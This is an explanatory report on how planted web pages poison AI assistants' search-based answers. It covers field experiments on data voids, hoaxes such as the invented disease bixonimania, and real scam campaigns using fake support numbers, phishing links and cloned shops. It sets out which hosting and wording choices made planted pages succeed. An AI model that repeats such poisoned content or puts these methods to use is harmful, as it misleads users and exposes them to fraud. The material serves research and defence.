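Guerra and colleagues wanted to know what makes a planted page succeed. Two of them drafted 90 ideas for false or absurd claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, covering all five types of data void. The others rejected any that might cause harm or already had material online. The remaining 56 included a claim that all small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red, and a theory that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside.

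The team used ChatGPT to generate one web page of 700 to 1,000 words for each void and checked each page by hand. Before publishing anything, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the voids. It denied 17 of the claims and related the other six to real concepts, so any invented details in later answers must have come from the planted pages.

The pages went to three kinds of site:

- Twenty went on a domain more than six years old, which other sites linked to and Google already indexed automatically ("high visibility").
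- Twenty-one went on new sites at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and the researchers submitted them to Google by hand ("medium visibility").
- Fifteen went on new GitHub Pages sites that the researchers left for search engines to discover ("low visibility").

Google indexed the high- and medium-visibility pages within 48 hours. The researchers also waited for AI companies' crawlers, which they saw on the old domain on day 10. They could not monitor crawlers on GitHub's servers. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about all 56 voids every day, and used the answers from day 25, when the results had settled.

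Day 25 is therefore when the assistants were tested, not how long the pages took to reach their answers. Some pages may have been available to the assistants within two days, but no one queried them that early. In the daily runs over the final five days, the outcome stayed the same for 66% to 77% of the voids, depending on the assistant. For the rest, a planted page appeared or disappeared, or an assistant switched between citing it and only listing it. A single check could easily miss a page that had appeared the day before.

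### Visibility mattered most

Each assistant answered a neutral, an excited and a skeptical question about each void, which made 504 answers. A planted page influenced 156 of them (31%), nearly always as a citation. The type of site made the largest difference:

| Site | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
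| New site, not submitted | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding the unsubmitted pages, the overall rate is 42%. Of the 41 pages on the old domain or the submitted sites, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine answers. For an attacker with a new website, submitting the page to Google may have determined whether it appeared in any answers, although 25 days is too short to show that an unsubmitted page never would.

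Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three assistants overall. However, Gemini used pages on the old domain more than five times as often as those on the new submitted sites, while ChatGPT used the new sites slightly more. They modelled visibility as having the same effect on every assistant, so their analysis could not detect this difference. The experiment also cannot show which property of the old domain helped, because that domain differed from the new sites in age, incoming links, hosting and method of indexing.

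The wording of the pages mattered much less. In a separate analysis of pages that ChatGPT retrieved for difficult search questions, the researchers had identified five features, such as statistics and accurate technical terms, that were associated with more retrieval or more citations. They put all five into 46 of the planted pages and none into the other ten. They detected no difference in success between the two groups, and could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds.

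### Breaking news and other types of void

Breaking-news pages influenced 49% of the answers on their topics, compared with 33% for strategic new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries.

These raw shares do not adjust for differences in where the pages were hosted, so the researchers also estimated odds ratios. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds for breaking news were 3.57 times the average across the five types, and those for problematic queries were 0.29 times the average. If the average chance were 30%, these ratios would mean a chance of about 60% for breaking news and 11% for problematic queries. The estimate for breaking news is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 8.2.

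Guerra and colleagues suggest that assistants' search systems favour recent pages and that loaded questions may make the models more cautious, but they did not test either explanation. Their "breaking news" pages attached an odd invented detail to a real but harmless event, such as a trade fair, and the results date from more than three weeks after publication. Reporters had no reason to write about details such as the colour of the aircraft, so the false page never had to compete with a true one. The experiment shows that attaching an invented detail to a recent event is an effective way to get it into AI answers, but it does not measure what happens in the first hours after a shooting, when rumours compete with news reports.

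### How users asked, and what warnings they got

Asking skeptically did little to protect users. Planted pages influenced 34% of the answers to excited questions, 31% of those to neutral ones and 28% of those to skeptical ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to the neutral question, as a user might after reading an attacker's forum post, the rate rose from 31% to 39%.

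When the assistants cited or used a planted page, they included a warning in 27% of answers, but the rate varied by assistant. ChatGPT included one in 15 of 45 answers, Sonar Pro in 15 of 48, and Gemini in 10 of 56. The rate was highest for ChatGPT with skeptical users (7 of 13) and lowest for Gemini with neutral users (1 of 18).

The researchers counted any expression of doubt near the citation as a warning, including a remark that the page was not an official source. A stricter definition, such as a plain statement that no other source supports the claim, would give a lower figure. The odds of a warning were twice the average for breaking-news answers and below average for answers about outdated terms. Warnings were therefore not rarest in the voids that were easiest to exploit.

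### The two designs compared

| | Liu and colleagues | Guerra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pages | 27 articles on three topics in the main experiment | 56 pages, one for each data void |
| Sites | Nine posting platforms that assistants often cite | One old domain, and new sites with or without submission to Google |
| Assistants | Ten, through their public interfaces | ChatGPT through its public interface, Gemini and Sonar Pro through programming interfaces |
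| Time of the answers | Daily, from day 1 to day 15 | Day 25 |
| Outcomes counted | Links and markers, separately | Content, a link or both |
| Overall result | 17.5% of answers in the first week had a link, 7.5% a marker | 31% of answers on day 25 |
| Time to first answer | From within a day to about a week | Not measured |
| Persistence after deletion | At least four days | Not measured |

The headline rates of 17.5% and 31% are not directly comparable, because the lower rate includes the days before assistants had found the articles and a topic that was not a data void. Liu and colleagues' tests with invented concepts, which had full-window rates of roughly 32% to 38%, are closer to Guerra and colleagues' conditions.

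The two studies seem to disagree about self-hosted pages. Liu and colleagues got no citations in a week from forty posts on a WordPress site, yet Guerra and colleagues influenced 29% of answers with single pages on brand-new GitHub sites. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they submitted their site to a search engine. If they did not, their result is consistent with that of Guerra and colleagues, who also had no success with unsubmitted sites. The shorter wait and the different topics could also have contributed. An attacker's own website can work, but it is less dependable than a popular posting platform.

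Both experiments used models that their makers have since replaced, such as GPT-5.2, which Guerra and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues expect their percentages to change as the assistants do, but they think their finding that citations concentrate on sites where almost anyone can post will last longer.

### Contested topics, coordinated pages, preprints and wikis

Neither study provides much evidence about topics that already have plenty of reliable coverage. The main evidence is Liu and colleagues' question about junior programmers, and its low rates suggest that existing coverage offers some protection. Guerra and colleagues attached one absurd claim about acrylic nails to the heavily reported case of Jeffrey Epstein, and it reached one answer in nine. A proper comparison is hard to design because varying the amount of coverage also means changing the topic. For ethical reasons, Liu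 and colleagues also excluded medical advice, finance, elections and public safety, so there is least evidence on the subjects where a false answer could do the most harm.

Coordinated campaigns are also largely untested. Guerra and colleagues used one page per void, so they describe their result as a lower bound. The main Fudan experiment used nine articles on each topic but did not compare them with a single article on the same topic, and its volume test used only one platform. A real campaign could spread pages over many domains so that they seem to confirm one another, and add comments and votes from fake accounts.

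One uncontrolled case suggests that publishing a very large number of pages may bring ChatGPT's page-fetching program even to a new domain. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a later project by Yesilyurt, the consultant who had tested a new website in 2025. In March 2026 Yesilyurt used GPT-4.1 to write about 50,000 pages of unchecked statistics in a day and published them on a newly bought domain. The project cost roughly $50, including 15,000 further articles. Google indexed almost all of the statistics pages within a week, but their visibility in its results collapsed after two ranking updates. ChatGPT's page-fetching program nevertheless visited the site about 72,000 times in 30 days. These visits don't show that ChatGPT cited the pages, and without markers or a comparison site nobody can say how much the number of pages contributed. Still, the project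 weakens any general conclusion from the 40 ignored WordPress posts.

Neither group planted anything on a preprint server or a wiki, although Wikipedia was the site that ChatGPT cited most in Liu and colleagues' survey. Results from Medium or Sohu may not apply to preprint servers or wikis. Preprint servers screen papers before posting them, which adds a delay before timing can begin, and wiki editors may remove a false article before any crawler sees it. Experiments there would also put false material into a record that scholars and encyclopedia readers rely on. Most of the evidence about these sites comes from individual hoaxes.

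## Case reports of hoaxes on preprint servers, blogs, wikis and forums

A case report follows one false story from publication to an AI answer. Unlike the field experiments, it usually has no comparison page or fixed schedule of questions, so the dates have to come from site records, saved answers and press reports. Two cases have enough dated evidence to reconstruct: an eye disease that a Swedish researcher invented in 2024 and a hot-dog-eating contest that a BBC journalist invented in 2026. Much less evidence is available for wikis, forums and breaking news.

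### What preprint servers check

A preprint server is a site where researchers post papers before any journal has reviewed them. Most servers screen papers only lightly before posting them. At arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, volunteer moderators check that a paper is scholarly and in the right subject category, but not whether its results are true. Newcomers usually need an endorsement from an established author. Preprints.org, which the publisher MDPI supports, also screens papers and labels them as not peer-reviewed.

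The number of papers makes even a light check hard to sustain. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. The limit may give moderators more time for each paper, but a limit of two a month would not have stopped the bixonimania hoax, which used one preprint in April and one in May.

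### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly discolours the eyelids and makes the eyes sore. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in the interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that few students, and few people working in AI, knew where language models get their information. The hoax was meant to leave a trail they could follow. ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026) adds that the researcher consulted an ethics adviser, chose a harmless condition, and picked a name that any doctor should find absurd, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

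The team published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Bixonimania appears on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes it as a real condition |
| 15 April 2024 | Preprints.org receives the first fake paper |
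| 26 April 2024 | The first fake paper goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake paper goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes a real study that mentions bixonimania |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the study |
| 7 April 2026 | The journal *Nature* reports the hoax |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second fake paper |

### The first known answer came before the preprints

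The bixonimania preprints cannot have caused the earliest known chatbot answer about the condition, although press accounts tend to present them as what fooled the chatbots. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates Copilot's statement that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition" to 13 April 2024. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, is credited to Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), all of them fictitious. Its Preprints.org record shows that the server received it on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next morning. Copilot therefore gave its answer two days before the team submitted the paper and 13 days before anyone could read it.

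Kumar gives 15 March as the date of the paper, but that date belongs to the blog. The preprint's own reference list supports this order of events, because it cites a Medium page that the team accessed on 30 March. (The entry ends with the words "Fictional Reference".)

The blog posts, perhaps with a few mentions on social media, were therefore the only known material about bixonimania on the web when Copilot answered. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that "even the blogs were picked up", which was a surprise because the word had been mentioned so rarely. The 29 days from 15 March to 13 April are an upper limit on the time between publication and answer, because nobody has published a log of daily questions and Copilot might have given the same answer weeks earlier.

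Copilot's sentence is also weak evidence that Copilot had found anything about the disease. The sentence contains no detail from the hoax, and a language model asked about an unfamiliar disease will sometimes answer as if the disease were real. Gemini's answer, which Smithsonian magazine dates only to April 2024, is better evidence. It attributed bixonimania to excessive exposure to blue light, which nobody could guess from the name, although the user's question might have mentioned it.

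The best evidence is Perplexity's prevalence figure of one in 90,000, which matches the preprint's abstract and so helps trace the answer's source. ThePrint lists this answer among those that appeared by mid-April. If that date is right, the figure cannot have come from the preprint. It may well have appeared first in a blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?". If it did not, ThePrint's date is too early for Perplexity's answer, which must have come after 26 April.

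### Search rather than training

Osmanovic Thunström's explanation begins with Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose collection of web pages developers use to train language models. ThePrint and the newsletter AI Central also emphasise training data. This explanation does not fit the timing of the April 2024 answers, because a model could hardly have been trained on a blog post from March and released within a month.

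By 2025 an assistant could have picked up the hoax through search or training, and the later answers do not show which. Withdrawing a preprint can remove it from search results, but not from a model that has already trained on it.

### What users had to ask

Some of the answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, and others followed questions about eyelid colour and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that a chatbot asked about pink eyelids would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies. If the user rejected those and mentioned long hours at a screen, the chatbot would suggest other kinds of discoloration and then bixonimania.

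The many pages about real eye conditions therefore protected people with sore eyes fairly well if they had never heard of bixonimania, but much less if they had seen the word on a blog and asked about it by name.

Even so, the wrong answer could have done some harm. According to the April preprint, bixonimania is easy to mistake for conjunctivitis, and wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks cured most patients. A reader with an actual infection might have bought the glasses and delayed treatment.

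### Jokes in the text, none in the abstract

The full text of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* contains many signs that it is a hoax. It reports 92% accuracy in detecting the disease and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It credits its funding to a "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" and thanks a colleague with a laboratory on the USS Enterprise. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The paper also wrongly defines blue light, perhaps deliberately, as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red.

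Apart from the wavelength error, none of these clues appears in the abstract. It describes a rare disorder, a possible link to blue light, a prevalence and an accuracy figure, in the usual style of a medical abstract. Search results and database records often contain only the abstract, and an assistant that received no more than that would have had only an odd disease name, some unfamiliar authors and a wrong range of wavelengths to go on. Commentators have taken the chatbots' failure to notice the clues as the main lesson of the case, but no published account establishes how much of the paper each assistant received. The case therefore does not show whether an assistant received the admission and failed to use it or never received it.

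The screeners at Preprints.org had the full text. They took ten days to approve the April paper. The May paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online two days after submission. Its title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design", which Osmanovic Thunström intended as "real BS", and its text describes fifty "made-up individuals". The longer wait for the April paper did not lead to a better decision, so delay alone may not be an adequate defence.

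### From a preprint into a journal

In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published a study by dermatologists at a medical college in Mullana, India, who had examined 250 real patients with dark circles around the eyes. In one sentence of its discussion, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) describes bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, adds that research on the mechanism is under way, and cites a source.

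Patients with mild dark circles averaged about 3.1 hours of screen time a day and those with severe ones about 6.6 hours, so a fake disease attributed to screens looked like support for the study's result. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools compile their references and do not read them, according to AI Central. That is plausible, but neither the citing sentence nor the reference shows how these authors found the preprint.

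Osmanovic Thunström also thinks that the citation made language models treat bixonimania as better established. Nobody has tested this by comparing answers from just before and just after the study appeared. ThePrint does report suggestive wording from March 2026, when some models still called bixonimania a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis". Banchhor and colleagues use "periorbital melanosis" for dark circles, while the fake papers use the term hyperpigmentation. An assistant that checked for a second source would have found one in a peer-reviewed journal, but that source cited the hoax.

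*Cureus* retracted the study on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication, because of references to a fictitious disease. AI Central credits the retraction to an inquiry from *Nature*, which published its report a week later.

### Two years without a correction

The May preprint stayed online for 23 months. Preprints.org withdrew it three days after *Nature*'s report, citing fabricated content, and has also taken down the April paper. In the weeks before the report, assistants still gave inconsistent answers. Some called bixonimania "not widely recognized", which implies that the invented disease is real but little known.

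After the report, the answers changed quickly. On 20 April, Kumar found that many commercial models now called the disease fictional, and supposed that their makers had updated a database. A simpler explanation is that searches for "bixonimania" now returned news articles about the hoax. For two years the word had been a data void, with pages only from the hoaxers and one mistaken journal article. Within days of the report, newspapers and magazines filled it with accurate pages.

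The change took at most 13 days, so stored copies of old pages cannot have delayed the correction for long. The falsehood had lasted because nobody had written a correction. Ordinary falsehoods rarely get a report in *Nature*, so the speed of this correction is a poor guide to how long they would last.

### A hot-dog champion on a personal website

Nobody checks a post on a personal website before it goes public. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, took advantage of this in February 2026 after a tip that people were changing what AI tools say about them just by publishing blog posts. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his own site, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, citing an invented championship in South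 Dakota.

A fake ranking of hot dog eaters took about 20 minutes to write. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that some of the other competitors were invented and the rest were real journalists who had agreed to take part. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact, but Claude did not.

A day is fast for ChatGPT, which first cited Liu and colleagues' invented engineering concept on day 4. It probably helped that Germain's site already existed, since an established domain also helped in Guerra and colleagues' experiment with Gemini. The topic helped too, because the page had hardly any competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic form a flat line.

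Claude may have avoided the hoax because it recognised the joke, failed to find the page or did not search at all. In Seer Interactive's test that winter, Claude missed Lindsey Vonn's crash, a real event reported worldwide. An assistant that misses new pages of every kind will avoid new hoaxes even if it is no better at judging them. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Guerra and colleagues tested Claude, so there is no larger sample to compare with Germain's.

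The answers diverged after the BBC published the story. The Donut's newsletter item *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (24 February 2026) reports that the trick still worked on Google's AI Overviews. A day later, an anonymous reader posted an answer from Grok in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). The answer called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion, described the article as deliberately fake and explained the experiment. Grok evidently had access to both the hoax and the press coverage, or to a page that described both.

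One newsletter and one anonymous comment suggest that a widely reported debunking can reach one assistant while another still repeats the hoax. They are too little evidence to measure how long hoaxes persist, and Germain's page was a different case from a deleted page. The title of the Schneier post attributes the problem to training data, but that route is too slow to explain this case either.

### Wikis

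Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and most changes go live immediately, before volunteers check them. English Wikipedia keeps new articles out of search engines until a volunteer has reviewed them or a set period has passed. ChatGPT cites Wikipedia heavily, so a false edit could in principle reach many users.

There seems to be no well-documented incident with both the time of a false edit and the time a search-augmented assistant first repeated it, even though wikis record the first automatically. A wiki's public history shows when each edit went live, what it changed and when somebody reversed it.

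These cases are also hard to document. Conversations with assistants are mostly private, and someone has to ask the right question while the false text, or a stored copy of it, is still in use. The text must also contain a detail that exists nowhere else. Many websites copy Wikipedia, and journalists sometimes repeat its errors, so an assistant could have taken a false date from any of those pages. A convincing case would need a saved, timestamped answer, a link to the version of the article that contained the error, and a search showing that the detail was new. Without these, a wrong answer that resembles a wrong edit is worth investigating but could be a coincidence.

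Bixonimania now has its own Wikipedia article, which describes it as a hoax. For an assistant that relies heavily on Wikipedia, that article may be a more lasting correction than the withdrawn preprints, which have little text left to retrieve.

### Forums

Reddit's volunteer moderators mostly remove posts after publication, although many communities automatically hold back posts from very new accounts. Jokes are common, and members recognise them from the tone of the discussion. An assistant that uses a single comment on its own can miss that context.

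The best-known example dates from May 2024, when Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Readers traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had posted about 11 years earlier. The case shows that a false claim in a forum comment can reach an AI answer even when nobody is trying to deceive. It doesn't show how quickly this can happen, because the comment was already a decade old when AI Overviews launched.

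A group hoax on a forum is harder to date than a blog post. It has no single moment of publication, because the thread grows for hours while members vote it up and other people copy it elsewhere. Reddit users staged such a hoax about the US vice-president in June 2026. Measuring how quickly a hoax like this reaches AI answers requires the time of the first post, the time of the first answer and a copy of the thread as it stood in between. The number of participants also matters, because an assistant can mistake twenty accounts repeating one invention for twenty independent sources.

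### A false hero at Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and a bystander named Ahmed al-Ahmed disarmed one of them. A page on a barely functional website that resembled a news outlet instead credited an IT professional called "Edward Crabtree". TechCrunch reported that day that Grok had repeated the false name. Grok later corrected the error.

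Someone must have written the page after the attack, so at most roughly a day passed between its publication and Grok's answer. No planted-page experiment has reproduced these conditions. The false name had an advantage while few outlets had identified the real man.

Grok may have read the page, the posts on X that had spread the name, or both. It can search X, and its correction attributed the mistake to viral posts. But a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, as with ChatGPT's account of its sources in Solis's test.

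### Why successes dominate the record

A single case can prove that something is possible. Germain's page proves that a false claim on a personal site can reach three widely used AI services within 24 hours. A case can also set an upper limit on how long a false claim takes to reach AI answers, as the 29 days do for bixonimania. A single case cannot give a success rate, because calculating one requires counting the failures too.

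People rarely write about hoaxes that fail. If 200 people each plant a false page, ten of the pages reach an answer, and only those ten people write about it, the true success rate is 5%, but every published case is a success. Anyone whose only attempt resembled the pages that Guerra and colleagues did not submit would probably have had nothing to publish. Reported speeds are biased in the same way, because a hoaxer who sees no result after a week may stop checking and never learn that the page reached an answer in the third week.

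Grok answers many questions in public posts on X, where a reporter can find a mistake and see exactly when it was made. If ChatGPT makes the same mistake in a private conversation, usually only the user sees it. More reports of errors by Grok would therefore not prove that it makes more errors.

Even the person behind a hoax can't see all the failures it causes. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that peer reviewers caught other papers that cited bixonimania, but a reference that a reviewer removes leaves no public trace. It is also unknown how many users heard about the disease from an assistant. A viral thread in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with it, but AI Central traced this figure to OpenAI's estimate of the number of questions ChatGPT receives each day on any health topic.

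## Campaigns observed on the open web

Osmanovic Thunström and Germain wanted the public to know about their hoaxes, but people who manipulate AI answers for money or political influence keep quiet, so most evidence about them comes from outsiders who went looking. Many of these outsiders sell protection against the manipulation they report. They choose which brands and questions to test, and alarming figures help them sell, though their findings may still be correct.

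### A fitness tracker that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, the annual consumer-rights show of China Central Television, the state broadcaster, exposed businesses that sell places in AI answers, using an imaginary fitness tracker as its example. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that the businesses could get a fake brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants within hours by planting fake reviews online.

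That speed is plausible because, in the $14 test purchase, Doubao repeated the researchers' invented details 88 minutes after they paid a vendor to post them. Neither case shows how often such attempts succeed, and a television programme has at least as much reason as a hoaxer to show a successful attempt and leave out any failures.

Luo and Chen distinguish this trade from older search manipulation, which usually pushes a real product above its rivals. Here the brand can be new to every model. The answer also looks normal. A shopper who asks for a good fitness tracker gets a numbered list of fitness trackers, so a tool that monitors the assistant for strange behaviour has nothing to detect.

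### Companies that sell AI visibility

GEO companies advertise openly. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues searched Google, Bing, Baidu, GitHub and the marketplace GooFish for GEO services and found 13 providers. Two of the Chinese providers sell AI marketing more broadly, and the researchers do not count them as confirmed GEO businesses.

| | Chinese market | English-language market |
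|---|---|---|
| Providers | 8 | 5 |
| Cheapest plans, where disclosed | $280 a year to $1,130 a month | $29 to $2,500 a month |
| Clients claimed, where disclosed | More than 40 to more than 800 | More than 5 to more than 500 |
| Monitor what assistants say about a client | 5 | 5 |
| Write or rewrite content | 8 | 5 |
| Post it on several outside platforms | 6 | 0 |
| Adapt the strategy to each platform | 4 | 0 |

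The service counts are approximate because they come from the researchers' list of individual providers, and the researchers' text gives somewhat different totals. For instance, the text counts only three companies that post on outside platforms. The client numbers are the companies' own claims, and the researchers did not test whether any of the services work.

The English-language companies advertised monitoring and writing. A hotel chain isn't deceiving anyone when it pays to learn whether ChatGPT mentions it, or rewrites its own website so that assistants can read it more easily. Posting on outside platforms is closer to the television case, because readers may mistake a paid post on a forum or blog for an independent opinion. The platforms offered include Sohu, Zhihu and WeChat, which Liu and colleagues also used for their planted articles. Western companies may sell the same service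 without advertising it, or under a name that the search terms missed.

Cost is only a minor obstacle. The vendor in the test purchase also offered a self-service option for $70 and a managed one for $140 a year. If the seller of Ulvexa made $20 on each bottle, seven sales would cover a year of the managed option.

### False telephone numbers

Scammers have long planted fake customer-service numbers where search engines will find them. In December, the security company Aurascape (2025) reported what it believed was the first real campaign to do this systematically for AI answers. The scammers had put false airline support numbers on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. According to Gizmodo, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews were among the services that presented such numbers as official.

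By September 2026, investigators had found more of this trade, which may also have grown. That month, the security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published a report called *Dark Sourcery*. Their detection system had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Thousands of new posts appeared every day on government and university websites and social networks. The scammers disguised the phone numbers so that filters missed them but models could still read them.

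A customer who wants to cancel a flight calls the number in the answer and reaches a professional-sounding call centre. The staff offer to cancel the flight for far more than the airline charges. Some victims may never realise they called the wrong company.

Scammers targeted 374 brands, but Globes doesn't report how many of those brands' customers would get a false number from ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Guerra and colleagues' daily runs also showed this variation, but a scam can succeed even if only some answers contain the false number. It would have helped the researchers to ask the same question 200 times and report how often the false number came up. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. Several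 of the impersonated companies told the researchers that it was not their responsibility, since nobody had broken into their systems.

Globes reports that even after the posts are removed, the assistants continue to draw on copies in public archives such as archive.org. These are separate from the stored copies that Chen and colleagues measured. An archive copy is a web page with its own address, and there is no reason to expect it to expire after a day.

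Some scammers target people who have already lost money. In *Dial F for Fraud*, Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation, describes scammers who planted PDF files for people looking for a number to report fraud on Apple Pay, Venmo or Cash App. Google's AI summary combined the files with legitimate advice and presented the scammers' number as a key contact. A phone number is much harder for a careful reader to check than a web address, and the correct advice around it makes it look more trustworthy.

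### Phishing pages

Netcraft is a company that finds phishing pages, which imitate login pages to steal passwords, and gets them taken down. In June 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the websites of large banks and retailers, and it reported the results in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). Of the 2,905 answers, 1.7% (about 49) contained a malicious link. Of all 20,706 links, 0.28% (about 58) were malicious, so an answer with a malicious link typically had just one, among several harmless links.

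A malicious link's position in an answer matters more than that average suggests. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. When Netcraft asked for the official website of the department store Kohl's, an AI search tool recommended a fake shop. Perplexity returned more malicious results than the other services on the same questions, but Netcraft gives no figures for each service.

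Netcraft found in a related 2025 test that 34% of the sites in the answers did not belong to the brand. The drop to 1.7% in 2026 does not show an improvement of that size, because the two tests counted different things. The 2025 test covered assistants that were not browsing, and it focused mainly on addresses that the models had made up and that a criminal could then register. The 2026 test counted links to working sites that criminals controlled.

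Netcraft's data do not establish that scammers are using GEO, although the company treats them as evidence of it. Criminals were building fake bank pages long before assistants could search, so an assistant may have picked up a page meant for ordinary email phishing. Distinguishing such pages from ones built for GEO would require something like comparing the fake pages that reached answers with those that did not. Netcraft advises brands to look for scams that use GEO and have them removed, and it sells that service.

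Microsoft has warned that criminals have also found ways to get AI tools to recommend malicious downloads, TechRadar reports. The tactic is a successor to the practice of pushing malicious download pages up the search results.

### Fake shops and a brand with no website

Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next absorbed it, and its official website disappeared. Customers kept looking for the shop, and by June ChatGPT's product lists included clones of it offering discounts of up to 80%. The clones took payments and delivered nothing. Ask Silver, a free service that checks websites for scams, found them through its users, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026).

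The closure created an outdated-term data void, because people were still searching for the name after the only site that could have answered them had gone. Such a void cannot fully explain why ChatGPT listed cloned sites, though, because it also listed a clone of Dunelm, a furnishings retailer that still has an official site.

*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a joint statement by Ask Silver and the British enforcement body National Trading Standards, lists five cloned sites and puts their traffic from AI recommendations at "hundreds of visitors per day". It doesn't explain how the traffic was measured, or whether the figure is for each site or for all five together.

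The statement attributes the problem to criminals who poison the models' training data. The research it cites shows that a small number of malicious documents can plant a hidden weakness in a model, but not that this happened to ChatGPT. Live search is a simpler explanation, because the clones were ordinary shop sites that a search for the brand could return, and a shopping answer with current prices and links needs fresh pages. The remedy depends on the cause, since a search service can drop a fake shop from its results, while a model that had learned to trust the shop might need retraining.

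In November, the brand-protection company Podqi ran a larger test. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. It collected 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky shop.

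If Podqi asked each assistant the same number of questions, about 9% of all answers included a risky shop and about 5% recommended one. That is several times Netcraft's rate for malicious links, but Podqi used a broader definition. It counted sites that sold knockoffs or posed as closed retailers, as well as those that impersonated existing ones. Podqi also included many small brands, which fared worst, and questions about regional websites, which were especially likely to bring up a risky shop. For instance, a small brand may have no Polish website, so a fake one has no competition.

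None of these fraud reports gives both the date a page went up and the date an assistant first used it. The best available limit comes from the Russell & Bromley case. If the criminals built the clones after the closure, the sites took at most about five months to reach ChatGPT, but they could have taken as little as an hour. Netcraft could probably provide a much tighter limit, since companies that track phishing pages often know when a domain was registered.

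### Propaganda and the flooding dispute

Pro-Kremlin websites have appeared in chatbot answers since at least 2024. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots that July with claims from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 31.75% of their answers, according to Lawfare. They treated front sites such as the "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post" as local American newspapers.

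Attention then moved to Pravda, a much larger network that Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* describes as a case of propaganda aimed at language models. Pravda republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels on about 150 websites, and it put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. It has few human readers, and many observers concluded that it was flooding the web with articles for crawlers to collect, so that AI systems would absorb its claims. This practice became known as "LLM grooming".

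NewsGuard's March 2025 audit is the main evidence for the flooding theory. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. About 33% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and 56 (12%) linked to articles from the network.

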